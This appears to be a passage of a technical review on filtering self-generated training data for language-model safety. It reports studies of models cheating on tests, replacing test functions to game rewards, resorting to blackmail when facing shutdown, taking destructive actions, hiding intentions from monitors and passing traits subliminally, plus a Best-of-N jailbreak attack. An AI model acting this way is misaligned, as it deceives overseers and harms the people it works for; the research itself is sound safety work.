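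Researchers call the general problem reward overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. They then selected responses with the smaller models and checked them with the large one. As selection became stronger, the large model's score first rose and then fell. For best-of-N, they described the gain with the formula

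d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β are constants they fitted to the data. The gain is greatest at d = α/(2β), after which further selection does harm. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem.

Meta used 10 to 30 draws for Llama 3, which is fairly mild selection because it allows a divergence of at most 2.4 nats, compared with 5.9 nats for 1,000 draws. Repeated rounds increase the divergence, which could explain why human ratings of ReST's translations peaked after one Grow step while the reward model's scores kept rising.

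*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides more recent evidence from the opposite task, in which an attacker looks for harmful responses. One of the attacks it tested, also called Best-of-N, makes small random changes to a harmful prompt, tries up to 10,000 versions, and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful. The researchers collected 6,642 responses from this and four other kinds of attack that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. Human labellers agreed in only 1,437 cases, or 22 per cent. In one comparison, Best-of-N appeared to be the most successful attack, but it was the least successful once the researchers corrected for the judge's mistakes.

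Safety training selects responses that the judge rates as safe, so the same process would collect unsafe responses that look safe. The 22 per cent figure doesn't show how often that would happen, because the researchers labelled only responses that the first judge had flagged and none that it had accepted.

### Noisy verdicts and majority votes

Reinforcement learning can tolerate a lot of random error. If the judge's verdict is the reward, with 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the average reward is

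s·t + (1 − s)f = f + (t − f)s

Raising the average reward therefore also raises the safe share s, as long as t is greater than f. Random mistakes only weaken the signal, multiplying it by t − f, which is 0.90 for the judge in the worked examples and 0.46 for the MLCommons judges. The argument fails if the model can change f, for instance by writing unsafe responses as stories, because it can then earn more reward without becoming safer.

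Mistakes are especially likely to be systematic when a model judges its own answers. One method is to take a majority vote among the model's answers and treat the winner as correct. If the model's most common answer is wrong, the vote selects it nearly every time and training reinforces it.

*RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su et al., 2025) compared several ways of training on such votes, using reinforcement learning instead of SFT. The table shows average single-attempt accuracy on six mathematics and science benchmarks.

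| Training signal | Qwen3-4B-Base | OctoThinker Hybrid-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.0% | 19.2% |
| Majority vote | 42.2% | 30.6% |
| RESTRAIN | 51.0% | 35.8% |
| Correct answers | 51.4% | 39.6% |

Majority voting gave Qwen3 less than a third of the improvement that correct answers did, and gave OctoThinker a little over half. Yu and colleagues found that the majority answer was much less reliable when few of the model's answers agreed, and that the model often produced a correct answer that was outvoted. Training Qwen3 only on questions with strong agreement raised its score from 42.2 to just 42.8 per cent.

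RESTRAIN weights every answer by how common it is, and gives less weight to questions on which the original model gave inconsistent answers. When even the most common answer has little support, it penalises all the responses. SFT on accepted responses has no direct equivalent of that penalty.

Majority voting would be a poor safety judge for the prompts that matter most, because if a model complies with a harmful request 80 per cent of the time, the majority answer is to comply. A model can still be a useful judge of its own work if it has information it lacked when it wrote the response. In *daVinci-Agency*, for example, GLM-4.6 compared its code with what human programmers had written.

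### When one classifier both filters and grades

A judge's errors also distort evaluation if the developer uses the same judge to test the trained model. The judge lets some unsafe responses into the training data, then scores similar responses from the trained model as safe. In the three-round example, the judge would record none of the failures it never detects, even as they grew from 1 to 5.5 per cent of responses.

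THINKSAFE has this weakness because Llama Guard both filtered its training data and graded every safety benchmark except the one for over-refusal. The GRPO model in the same comparison was even more exposed, because its safety reward was Llama Guard's estimated probability that a response was safe.

One experiment suggests that THINKSAFE's results did not depend heavily on using the same classifier as both filter and grader. Lee and colleagues repeated the method with WildGuard as the filter, apparently keeping Llama Guard as the grader. If the original results had depended heavily on the shared classifier, safety scores should have dropped noticeably. Instead, the average score changed by less than one percentage point for each of the seven models, rising for some and falling for others.

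However, the choice of filter could have had little effect on some of these models. With the steering prompt in place, Llama Guard rejected only 0.16 per cent of Qwen3-8B's responses to harmful prompts, so the training data would have been almost the same without a filter. It rejected 4.8 per cent for the smallest Qwen3 model and 12.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B. If Llama Guard missed half of the DeepSeek model's unsafe responses, up to 15 per cent of the accepted set would have been unsafe. If it missed only 4 per cent, as in the test by Eiras and colleagues, at most 0.6 per cent would have been. WildGuard and Llama Guard may also miss some of the same unsafe responses, and swapping one for the other wouldn't reveal this.

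Having people grade a sample of the trained model's responses would be a much stronger check. A developer can also keep one judge out of training and use it only for testing. Maple and colleagues go further and keep their judges' prompts and component models secret, so that companies can't tune their models to those judges.

### Reducing the damage

Raising the share of safe responses among the samples is often more effective than improving the judge. If a steering prompt raises that share from 2 to 90 per cent, the unsafe share of the responses the example judge accepts falls from 72 to 0.6 per cent. This is a strong reason to steer even when a developer could generate thousands of unsteered samples. But steering helps less if the model has little safety knowledge to draw on.

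A second judge helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose 2 per cent of the samples are safe, and the developer keeps only responses that both judges accept. If each judge has the example judge's error rates and their mistakes are independent, the unsafe share of the kept responses falls from 72 to 12 per cent. If the second judge also accepts half of the unsafe responses that the first accepts, the share falls only to 58 per cent. Adding a judge also leaves more prompts without an accepted response. With eight draws per prompt and independent mistakes, the chance of keeping at least one response falls from 43 to 15 per cent.

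The evidence on combining judges is mixed. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant got their best results from a jury of three models, chosen partly because some of the models' biases pointed in opposite directions. The jury was more robust overall than the individual judges, but apologies and the order of the responses still influenced it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges often made the same mistakes. Three of its four judges were right about 51 to 59 per cent of the time overall, but only 17 to 30 per cent of the time on responses that all the others had misjudged. The study used responses that another judge had already flagged, mostly wrongly, so it probably overstates how often judges fail together in ordinary use.

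A developer can also change judges between rounds. If the second judge catches 95 per cent of the responses that the original judge always misses, those responses make up 0.3 per cent of the result instead of 5.2 per cent. This takes no more resources than using the same judge twice.

Stricter thresholds reduce false acceptances but also reject more safe responses. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the classifier Qwen3Guard could label a response as disputed. Treating disputed responses as unsafe lowered its false-acceptance rate from 55 to 40 per cent but raised its rejection of safe responses from 7 to 15 per cent. If 20 per cent of the samples were safe, this stricter setting would shrink the accepted set by about a fifth and lower its unsafe share only from 70 to 65 per cent. Changing the threshold helps little if the judge's scores barely separate safe responses from unsafe ones.

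Some strict-looking rules don't make individual examples any cleaner, such as the rule in the unsteered version of THINKSAFE that all five sampled responses must pass. If the judge's verdicts on the five are independent, the response chosen for training is just as likely to be unsafe as any other accepted response to that prompt. The rule makes the dataset cleaner only by dropping the prompts on which the model behaves badly.

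Human audits can reveal mistakes that all the judges share. If 5 per cent of accepted responses contain a particular mistake, a random sample of 59 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.1 per cent contain it, the developer would need to read about 3,000 responses for the same chance. Unsafe examples are concentrated in prompts with low acceptance rates, so a developer with limited time should check the accepted responses to those prompts first.

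People make mistakes too. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reviewers re-examined 84 responses on which an automatic evaluator had disagreed with the first human label. Without knowing either verdict, they overturned 18 of the human labels. Reviewing only the disagreements can make an evaluator look better but never worse, because it leaves out cases where the person and the evaluator made the same mistake. Maple and colleagues had nine people label the same 40 responses. The reliability score for their labels was 0.88 for the final verdict, but only 0.63 for whether a response gave practical help and 0.54 for whether it treated harmful behaviour as acceptable.

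An auditor should read a random sample of accepted responses without seeing the judge's verdicts, and a second person should check the difficult ones. Even then, an audit can find only faults visible in the text, and a model can pick up unwanted traits from examples that a perfect judge would accept.

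## What accepted examples teach besides the behaviour that was checked

The trained model can misbehave even if the judge is right about every response it accepts. SFT makes everything in those responses more probable, including the model's reasoning, tone and assumptions about the user as well as the behaviour the judge checked.

Filtering changes the frequency of an unchecked feature only if the judge accepts responses with that feature at a different rate from responses without it. A judge that perfectly detects harmful instructions would therefore not reduce flattery, unless flattery is more common in harmful responses than in harmless ones.

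Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that a model can have more of an unwanted trait after training than before, even when no training example openly displays that trait.

### Honest solutions sampled with a bad instruction

In 2025, researchers tried to make a model cheat by training it only on honest solutions. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, simple programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by treating the wrong one as a special case, which the researchers counted as cheating.

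While sampling, the researchers told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution, and warned that it would otherwise get no reward. With this instruction it cheated 28 per cent of the time. They drew ten responses to each problem and selected honest ones, using a language model as judge. They also searched the results by hand and removed two or three cheats that the judge had missed. This left 146 honest solutions. They then deleted the instruction from the prompts and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the solutions.

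After training on prompts with the instruction deleted, the model cheated more than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers left the instruction in, the model cheated less after training, as one would expect. Deleting the instruction therefore accounts for the difference. THINKSAFE uses the same procedure with the opposite kind of instruction.

The most likely explanation is the reasoning that came before the honest answers. The model mentioned the test cases in half of its reasoning traces, stated an intention to pass them in 32 per cent, and pointed out that one was wrong in 20 per cent. In one accepted example, it considered adding special cases to satisfy the wrong tests, then wrote a correct function for finding the smallest of three numbers. Training on such examples without the instruction teaches the model to think about the tests even when it isn't asked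 to.

This could outweigh the honest answers. Suppose the model cheats 30 per cent of the time when its reasoning discusses the tests and 1 per cent of the time otherwise, and that the instruction raises the share of responses that discuss the tests from 10 to 60 per cent.

| Stage | Responses that discuss the tests | Responses that cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, no instruction | 10% | 3.9% |
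| Sampling with the instruction | 60% | 18.4% |
| After filtering | 51% | 0% |
| After training, if discussing the tests leads to cheating as often as before | 51% | 15.9% |

A model that perfectly matched the filtered data would not cheat, because the data contains no cheating. But training on 146 examples may change the topics of a model's reasoning more easily than the actions that follow. In this example, training would have to cut the rate of cheating after such reasoning from 30 to below 7 per cent just to keep overall cheating from rising.

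By the same arithmetic, the same training data would reduce cheating in a model that already cheats a lot. If a model discusses the tests 90 per cent of the time and cheats in 60 per cent of those cases, its cheating would fall from 54 to 31 per cent. The researchers saw a similar pattern when they trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's solutions. GPT-4o cheated more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which started with high rates, cheated less. Every model still cheated more after training without the instruction than after training with it.

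Some readers of the experiment objected that the dataset is small and covers one kind of task, although the researchers first saw the effect in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge. Others said the data was hardly clean if so much of the reasoning was about passing tests. The researchers looked at ten random examples and found two clearly suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent. They didn't test fine-tuning on the programs without the reasoning, which would show how much the reasoning matters.

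Another objection is that the model trained only on cheats may have learned to cheat mainly when told to, because its training prompts included the instruction to cheat. This could explain why honest examples produced nearly as much cheating. When the researchers removed the instruction from both sets of prompts, training on cheats had the stronger effect. Comparing honest examples with and without the instruction is fairer, and that comparison supports the main finding.

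The researchers think this mechanism almost certainly doesn't explain why leading commercial models cheat. It still matters for steering prompts in safety training. If an instruction tells the model that a request is harmful, many accepted responses will contain reasoning that assumes the request is harmful. Training on these responses without the instruction then teaches the model to see harm in requests that aren't labelled harmful. Developers want this for harmful requests, but it could also make the model suspicious of harmless ones.

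### Replacing responses compared with dropping them

Google DeepMind's interpretability team also studied why filters fail, using a larger dataset and traits that Google DeepMind's own models already had. The team started with a version of Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained. It took 10,000 random prompts from the SFT data for Olmo 3, an open model from another organisation, and paired them with four sets of responses. One set was the original Olmo responses, which came from the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The other three came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.

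After fine-tuning a separate copy of Gemini 3 Flash on each set, the team tested for three traits:

- Blackmail: whether the model resorts to blackmail in a contrived scenario where it acts as an agent and has the opportunity.
- Date confusion: whether the model doubts that the year is 2026 when it summarises documents from that year. The test used 800 prompts.
- Negative emotion: how much distress the model expresses when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong, on a scale from 0 to 10.

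Blackmail and date confusion persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the responses, but not with the original Olmo responses. The prompts were identical, so the responses must have caused most of the difference. Results with Kimi and GLM as teachers fitted the same pattern. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team switched from Gemini's usual SFT prompts to the Olmo prompts, and the choice of teacher hardly affected it.

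The team then looked for the examples responsible. It suspected that date confusion came from the 734 prompts where a response mentioned a date (about 7 per cent of the data), and that blackmail came from the 540 prompts where a response involved role-play (about 5 per cent). It ran four versions of the training for each group.

| Responses to the suspected prompts | Responses to all other prompts | Trait after training |
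|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Olmo | Present |
| Dropped | Olmo | Absent |
| Olmo | Gemini | Absent |
| Dropped | Gemini | Present |

The last two rows matter most for filtering. Replacing Gemini's responses to the suspected prompts with Olmo's removed the trait, while dropping the same prompts had almost no effect. The team thinks the model still learns the trait from related behaviour elsewhere in the data. Without an Olmo response about a date to show it a different way to behave, the model generalises from the other 93 per cent of Gemini's responses.

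Blackmail was also easier to introduce than date confusion. Using Gemini's responses to 89 prompts from a safety dataset increased blackmail, even though they made up less than 1 per cent of the training data. At least one of the two teachers had refused each of these prompts. A model may score low on blackmail because it fails to notice the opportunity. The original Olmo model almost never noticed it. Gemini 3 Flash trained on Olmo's responses noticed it slightly less often than the other versions, but was the least likely to use blackmail when it did notice.

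A researcher working independently got a similar result with a teacher and student from different companies. After training on responses from Google's Gemma 4, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super resorted to blackmail in about 26 per cent of trials, up from 5 per cent. Dropping the 4 per cent of prompts that involved role-play left the rate at 26 per cent, but replacing the responses to those prompts with another model's lowered it to 9 per cent.

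The same researcher trained a small Llama model on Qwen's responses to 20,000 ordinary prompts. A classifier flagged only four of these responses as being about politically sensitive Chinese topics. Even with those four removed from the training data, the trained model denied about 35 per cent of documented facts on such topics, compared with about 1 per cent before training. Follow-up work suggests that more general political content may have passed on the trait, so a broader filter might have worked better.

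### Competing explanations for failed filters

Google DeepMind's team considered seven explanations. Its experiments provide strong evidence against some of them for blackmail and date confusion, but don't narrow them to one cause.

| Explanation | What the experiments suggest for blackmail and date confusion |
|---|---|
| Mild examples of the trait pass the filter, and the model generalises from them | Still possible |
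| Subliminal learning: the teacher's responses carry hidden traces of the trait | Unlikely to be the main cause, because teacher and student had different starting weights |
| The model learns in training that it is Gemini and adopts traits it associates with Gemini from pretraining | A simple version is unlikely, because the three traits behaved differently |
| The model infers a general character from the SFT examples, and that character includes the trait | Still possible, with mild support |
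| The prompts don't show how to behave in the test, so the model falls back on pretraining | Unlikely, because changing only the responses removed the traits |
| Certain prompts cause the trait whatever the responses are | Unlikely, for the same reason |
| Pretraining fixes the trait, and no SFT data can change it | Ruled out, because the Olmo responses removed the traits |

The mild support for an inferred character comes from randomly mixing the two teachers' responses. Date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini responses, as expected if each response made a Gemini-like character slightly more plausible. But many weak examples of the trait could produce the same rise. Negative emotion remains unexplained. Gemini's usual prompts may leave the right behaviour unclear, or they may draw frustrated responses that the Olmo prompts don't.

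The main experiment is close to self-distillation but not an example of it, because the teacher and student were different Gemini models. Rejection sampling also combines replacing responses with dropping prompts. When the judge rejects one response to a prompt and accepts another, the prompt stays in the training set with a better response from the same model. Google DeepMind's replacements, however, came from different model families with different habits, and in the GPT-4o-mini experiment, honest responses from the same model were not enough to prevent cheating. When the judge rejects every response, the prompt is dropped from the training set, as it was in the versions where filtering failed.

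### Subliminal learning

A trait can also pass between models through data that seems unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded every response that contained anything except numbers in a strict format. When they fine-tuned the original model on the remaining responses, without the owl instruction, it named owls as its favourite animal much more often.

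The same result held for other animals, for trees and for harmful behaviour. A model trained on number sequences from a misaligned teacher became misaligned, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Misalignment also passed to models trained on step-by-step mathematical reasoning, although the researchers had kept only harmless examples with correct answers. Neither language-model classifiers nor the researchers, reading the data themselves, could reliably find the trait in it.

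In these experiments, the effect depended on the teacher and student sharing a starting model. Training on numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher passed the trait to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5. The trait also passed in both directions between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier model.

Cloud and colleagues also prove that, with shared starting weights, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher. A simplified version of the argument shows why the subject of the text doesn't matter. Let d be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. While the student still has the starting weights, the KL divergence of the teacher from the student is approximately

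½ dᵀF d

where the matrix F records how changes in the weights affect the probabilities of responses to the training prompts. The step that reduces this divergence fastest goes in the direction Fd. Its overlap with d is dᵀFd, which is twice the divergence and so can never be negative. If the teacher's number sequences differ from the student's at all, learning them also moves the student partly in the direction that produced the love of owls.

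Rejection-sampled self-distillation always meets the condition of shared starting weights, because the teacher is the student itself or a version of it. In the simplest case the two are identical, so the difference d is zero and there is nothing to transfer. The model keeps the traits it already has, though whether repeated self-training strengthens them is a separate question. A steering prompt creates a difference, because the teacher is then the model with an added instruction. Cloud and colleagues made their owl-loving teacher this way. Several rounds of STaR or ReST-EM also create a difference, because the developer samples from the newest model but fine-tunes the original. A trait picked up in one round could therefore pass into the next through examples that show no sign of it.

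### How robust hidden transfer is

Researchers disagree about how much subliminal learning matters outside the laboratory. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common shortcut that freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones. In their tests on Qwen and Gemma models, the effect was strongest with a moderate number of added weights and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights.

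The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. In one test, a Qwen model trained on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves named wolves 50 per cent of the time with the system prompt used in training, but 13 per cent of the time with no system prompt.

Later evidence weakens the claim that LoRA is necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found the effect after training all the weights of Pythia-160M, a very small open model. They also found a much weaker effect between models with different starting weights. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97 per cent of trained students had a stronger preference for the chosen animal than every control student, and the median increase among those students was 35 percentage points. With different starting weights and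 a different order of pretraining data, the figures were 19 per cent and 0.8 points.

*Phantom transfer*, an effect related to subliminal learning, crosses model families through ordinary instruction data. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes earlier work in which a prompted teacher passed on sentiments this way, even after researchers had paraphrased the whole dataset. This makes Google DeepMind's argument against subliminal learning less conclusive, since different starting weights don't completely rule it out.

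Tang and colleagues also identified part of the signal. They counted how often a biased teacher produced each number, then built new sequences by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. These sequences kept 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in larger OLMo models. A judge that reads one example at a time can't detect such a signal, because it exists only across the whole collection and no single sequence is unusual.

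### Hidden transfer in agents

Inherited preferences matter more in safety training for agents, because an agent can act on them. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) fine-tuned a teacher, Llama 3.1 8B, on 150 tasks where the right answer was to delete something. The teacher then wrote 400 plans for safe tasks, such as reading files and producing reports. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word like "remove", "wipe" or "clean", and trained a fresh copy of Llama 3.1 8B on the rest.

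The student was tested on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could either destroy something or take a reversible step such as archiving it. Its first action was destructive in 35.5 per cent of trials, compared with 1.2 per cent for the original model. In a separate test where the student's actions took effect, 33.9 per cent of its attempts irreversibly destroyed something, compared with 6.4 per cent for the original model.

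These figures are uncertain, because the rate of destructive first choices varied from 9 to 60 per cent across three training runs. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safety training by itself, as *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* points out. Dang and colleagues therefore trained another student on plans from a teacher that had learned reversible actions in the same format. Distillation alone accounted for some of the change in the single-step test. It accounted for none of the change when agents could investigate before acting, but the preference for deletion still had an effect in that setting.

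The filter may have made the transfer worse, because heavy selection can leave its own pattern in the data. The filter kept only 64, 245 and 127 of the 400 plans in the three runs, compared with at least 397 for the control teachers. Dang and colleagues report that having a language model audit the examples one by one didn't prevent the transfer either.

Misalignment can pass from teacher to student even when the student never trains on the teacher's text. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested on-policy distillation, where the student writes the responses and the teacher only scores the tokens. They found that it transferred misalignment more strongly than SFT on the teacher's responses. The data affected how much misalignment the student picked up, while the teacher determined which kinds of task were most affected. An aligned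 teacher could also reverse the misalignment. Choosing which model or instruction produces the training signal may therefore matter more than inspecting individual responses.

### Removing every confirmed hack

The experiments so far involve a teacher with a trait or an instruction that encourages one. In November 2026, Wong, Engels and Nanda showed in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that a correct filter can fail without either. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole. The model could get a wrong program to pass by replacing the function that ran the tests with its own version.

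One experiment used perfect labels to remove every confirmed hack from the training signal, but hacking still took over in four of ten runs. The model wrote no separate reasoning in these experiments, so suspicious reasoning can't explain the result.

This happened because a response counted as a hack only if it replaced the test function and also failed to solve the problem. If the model replaced the function but still solved the problem, the response stayed in training and earned full reward. Wong and colleagues conclude that removing hacks without penalising them never taught the model that replacing the tests was wrong.

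This selection could encourage the behaviour. Suppose 10 of 100 responses replace the test function, and the model solves 20 per cent of problems either way. Selection keeps the two of those ten that are correct and removes the other eight as hacks. Of the 90 ordinary responses, 18 succeed and 72 fail. Replacing the function now appears in 10 per cent of the remaining successes and none of the remaining failures, so GRPO makes it more likely.

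Given the same data, rejection-sampled self-distillation would instead train only on the 20 successes, two of which replace the function. That is 10 per cent, the same as before filtering, so SFT would neither encourage nor discourage the behaviour. This is an advantage over GRPO in this example, but later reinforcement learning could still amplify the behaviour. A judge that rejected every attempt to replace the tests, including the harmless ones, would address the problem directly. For the same reason, Wong and colleagues recommend pairing this kind of filtering with a sensitive monitor that also catches attempts, even if it raises more false alarms.

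### Unsafe behaviour kept from the original model

Staying close to the original model preserves its abilities, along with bad habits that the training examples don't address. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* found signs that such habits remained in student models that had learned safety reasoning from stronger teachers' examples, which Llama Guard had filtered before training.

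The students still gave some unsafe responses, often after reasoning about safety. Many of the prompts that produced an unsafe response at first also produced safe ones in more than half of eight attempts. When a student gave an unsafe response, its token probabilities and internal activations stayed closer to those of the original model. The researchers took this to mean that the unsafe behaviour came from the original model and had survived training.

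The researchers tested the idea by generating eight responses to each prompt and choosing the one whose internal activations least resembled the original model's. This lowered the success rate of attacks by 28 to 35 per cent on average across three benchmarks, whereas choosing at random made almost no difference. After further training with GRPO, the same selection lowered it by 22 to 48 per cent, so the unchecked traits learned from accepted examples also persisted through reinforcement learning.

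The selection method also reduced scores by about 8 per cent on mathematics and about 11 per cent on general knowledge, so it sometimes rejected good responses for being familiar. The link between unsafe responses and the original model is a correlation, and any model that only partly learns to refuse would probably show it. The students in this experiment learned from other models. Training a student on its own responses does less to change its original behaviour, so the problem could be at least as large in self-distillation, although this experiment didn't test it.

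### Recontextualization

If a model absorbs the influence of a sampling instruction when it is trained without that instruction, a developer can use the effect deliberately. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes recontextualization, in which the developer samples responses with a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then trains the model on them with a prompt that permits it. For example, a model might be told never to change the tests while solving programming problems, then be trained on the same solutions with a prompt that says changing the tests is fine.

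Recontextualization reverses the GPT-4o-mini experiment, in which the sampling prompt encouraged cheating more than the training prompt did and the model learned to think about cheating without encouragement. Recontextualization samples with a stricter prompt than it trains with, so the model learns to behave honestly even with permission to cheat. THINKSAFE and deliberative alignment also sample with a strict prompt, but they train with an ordinary one. Recontextualization widens the gap by training with a permissive prompt.

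The unchecked content of accepted responses can therefore also be useful. When a response contains both an honest answer and reasoning that takes the rules seriously, SFT reinforces both, even though the filter checked only the answer. But the strict prompt can also have side effects, such as the vague warnings that Meta's safety instruction produced in Llama 2.

A related method, inoculation prompting, changes only the prompt used in training. The developer adds text that asks for or permits the unwanted behaviour, so that the model connects the behaviour with that text, and then leaves the text out when people use the model. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two Qwen models exploited a loophole almost 100 per cent of the time during training with an added sentence, and that the exploitation almost disappeared when the sentence was removed.

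Such protection can be fragile, because the behaviour is still in the model. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* says that inoculation gives only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. It also describes work in which sentences similar in form to the training prompt brought the misalignment back, even when they meant the opposite. Some of the benefit may come from having a fixed prompt during training, regardless of its content.

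### What a filter on outcomes can remove

Filtering works best when the judge can detect the unwanted behaviour, the training prompts often elicit it, and the same prompts also elicit good responses. Plain compliance with an obviously harmful request meets these conditions.

A filter on outcomes can't remove a trait that accepted and rejected responses share equally. It also can't remove behaviour that appears only on prompts outside the training set, or a pattern that exists only across many examples. Dropping more data doesn't necessarily help, because the remaining examples may imply the same behaviour.

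A developer can also have the judge check the reasoning. In the hypothetical cheating example, rejecting every response that discusses the tests would leave 40 per cent of the samples instead of 82 per cent, and the remaining examples would no longer teach the model to think about the tests. But this selection could also favour responses that cheat without mentioning it. Wong and colleagues point to earlier work in which penalising suspicious reasoning led models to hide their intentions while continuing the bad behaviour. Checking the reasoning is therefore safer when the judge also checks the action and the developer tests the trained model for traits that neither check covers.

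## Whether the training carries over to new situations

A developer can't train a model on every situation it will meet, so safety training has to improve the model's behaviour on prompts outside the training set. A filter doesn't guarantee this, because it only selects among responses to prompts the developer already has.

The most detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic, which tested whether its Claude models would take an unethical route to their goal when a honeypot scenario offered one. In one scenario, an agent reading a company's emails learns that it is about to be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to stop its models from using blackmail and similar tactics. A shorter account by Anthropic, also titled *Teaching Claude why*, reports a blackmail rate of up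 to 96 per cent for Claude Opus 4.

Nearly all of the Claude 4 models' safety training consisted of ordinary chats, without the tools that agents use. Kutasov and colleagues think this was the main cause of the misbehavior. In the honeypots, the models seemed to treat the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and to behave as a fictional AI would. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had a name other than Claude.

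### Filtered responses to honeypots

The first remedy was plain rejection-sampled self-distillation. The researchers used Claude to write tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the tests, such as one in which an agent could sabotage a competing AI. They sampled responses and had a prompted language model discard every transcript in which the assistant took the opportunity to misbehave. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts (30 million tokens).

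The average misalignment rate on three honeypots (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. Filtering by the score of a preference model (a type of reward model) worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that this model, like Claude, was bad at judging how an agent should behave in such scenarios.

Sampling responses with a steering prompt gave much better results. The best prompt instructed the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. After the same kind of filtering, training on these responses lowered the misalignment rate to about 3 per cent. With 85 million tokens of this data, the rate fell to about 1 per cent.

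### Why the same action taught different amounts

The assistant resisted temptation in every transcript in both datasets, but its reasons differed between them. In an unsteered example, an agent that assesses damaged boats reads emails suggesting that it sabotage a rival system. Most of the published excerpt is about the rival's poor safety record and the agent's own goals, and the agent rules out sabotage only at the end. In a steered example, an agent could falsify performance data to avoid an unfair comparison. It explains that this would be deceptive and against the rules, then decides to object openly through the proper channels.

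SFT trains the model on every token of a response, and the decision may take up only a sentence. The unsteered example therefore mostly teaches the model to analyse a rival's faults. The steered one teaches it to consider honesty and legitimate authority, which also matter when the model is tempted to blackmail someone. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in the examples matter more than the actions. These reasons are the explanations in the visible response, since the researchers had turned off the model's separate private reasoning.

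The result may also be weak because filtering changes the training target little when most responses are accepted. If Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of the training scenarios too, the acceptance rate *a* was 0.78. Filtering would then make each accepted response only 1.28 times as likely, and the target would be 0.25 nats from the original model. Many accepted responses would also have avoided wrongdoing because the model never considered it. Steering changes which accepted responses are common, so the model has more to learn from them.

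de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested the role of reasons on a much simpler behaviour. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics solutions with the final answer in a box, then measured how often it boxed its answers to other kinds of question.

| Sentence added to each training response | Boxed answers outside mathematics |
|---|---|
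| None | 10.3% |
| "I always put my final answer in" a box | 94.5% |
| "This is one question from a larger set of problems" | 62.5% |

Stating the rule made the behaviour carry over almost completely, and the rate was still 97.4 per cent when the researchers excluded the boxed answers from the training loss. But one irrelevant sentence achieved more than half of the improvement, which the researchers cannot explain. Other irrelevant sentences gave rates as low as 21.5 per cent, so the content of the reason still seems to matter. Some of the effect of Anthropic's steered data could also come from features unrelated to ethics, such as a more uniform structure. Training on responses sampled with an irrelevant instruction would help to test this.

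### Which prompts survive the filter

Steering may also have changed which scenarios entered the training set, since a filter is most likely to drop the prompts on which the model behaves worst. If the model never misbehaved on 70 per cent of the prompts and misbehaved three-quarters of the time on the other 30 per cent, its overall failure rate would be 22.5 per cent, close to Claude Sonnet 4's rate on the tests. The table shows how several sampling rules would change the share of difficult prompts.

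| Sampling rule | Difficult prompts in the training set |
|---|---|
| One response per prompt, kept if accepted | 10% |
| The same, with steering that cuts failures on difficult prompts to 5% | 29% |
| Eight responses per prompt, one accepted response kept | 28% |
| Five responses per prompt, prompt kept only if all five pass | 0.04% |

Under the first rule, the training set over-represents situations the model already handles well. Lee and colleagues used the last rule for the unsteered version of THINKSAFE.

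Kutasov and colleagues repeated some of their comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each dataset and got similar results, so the amount of data doesn't explain the benefit of steering. Datasets of equal size can still contain different prompts, so a stricter test would use only the scenarios that produced an acceptable response both with and without steering. Any remaining difference would then come from the responses.

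*DART-Math* (2024) measured this kind of selection in a mathematics dataset built by rejection sampling from the MATH training problems. The hardest of the five difficulty levels was the largest group in the original set, but more than half of its problems were missing from the new dataset, and the rest supplied only 10.5 per cent of the responses. The models could solve hard problems given enough attempts, and found correct answers to more than 99 per cent of a set of MATH test problems this way.

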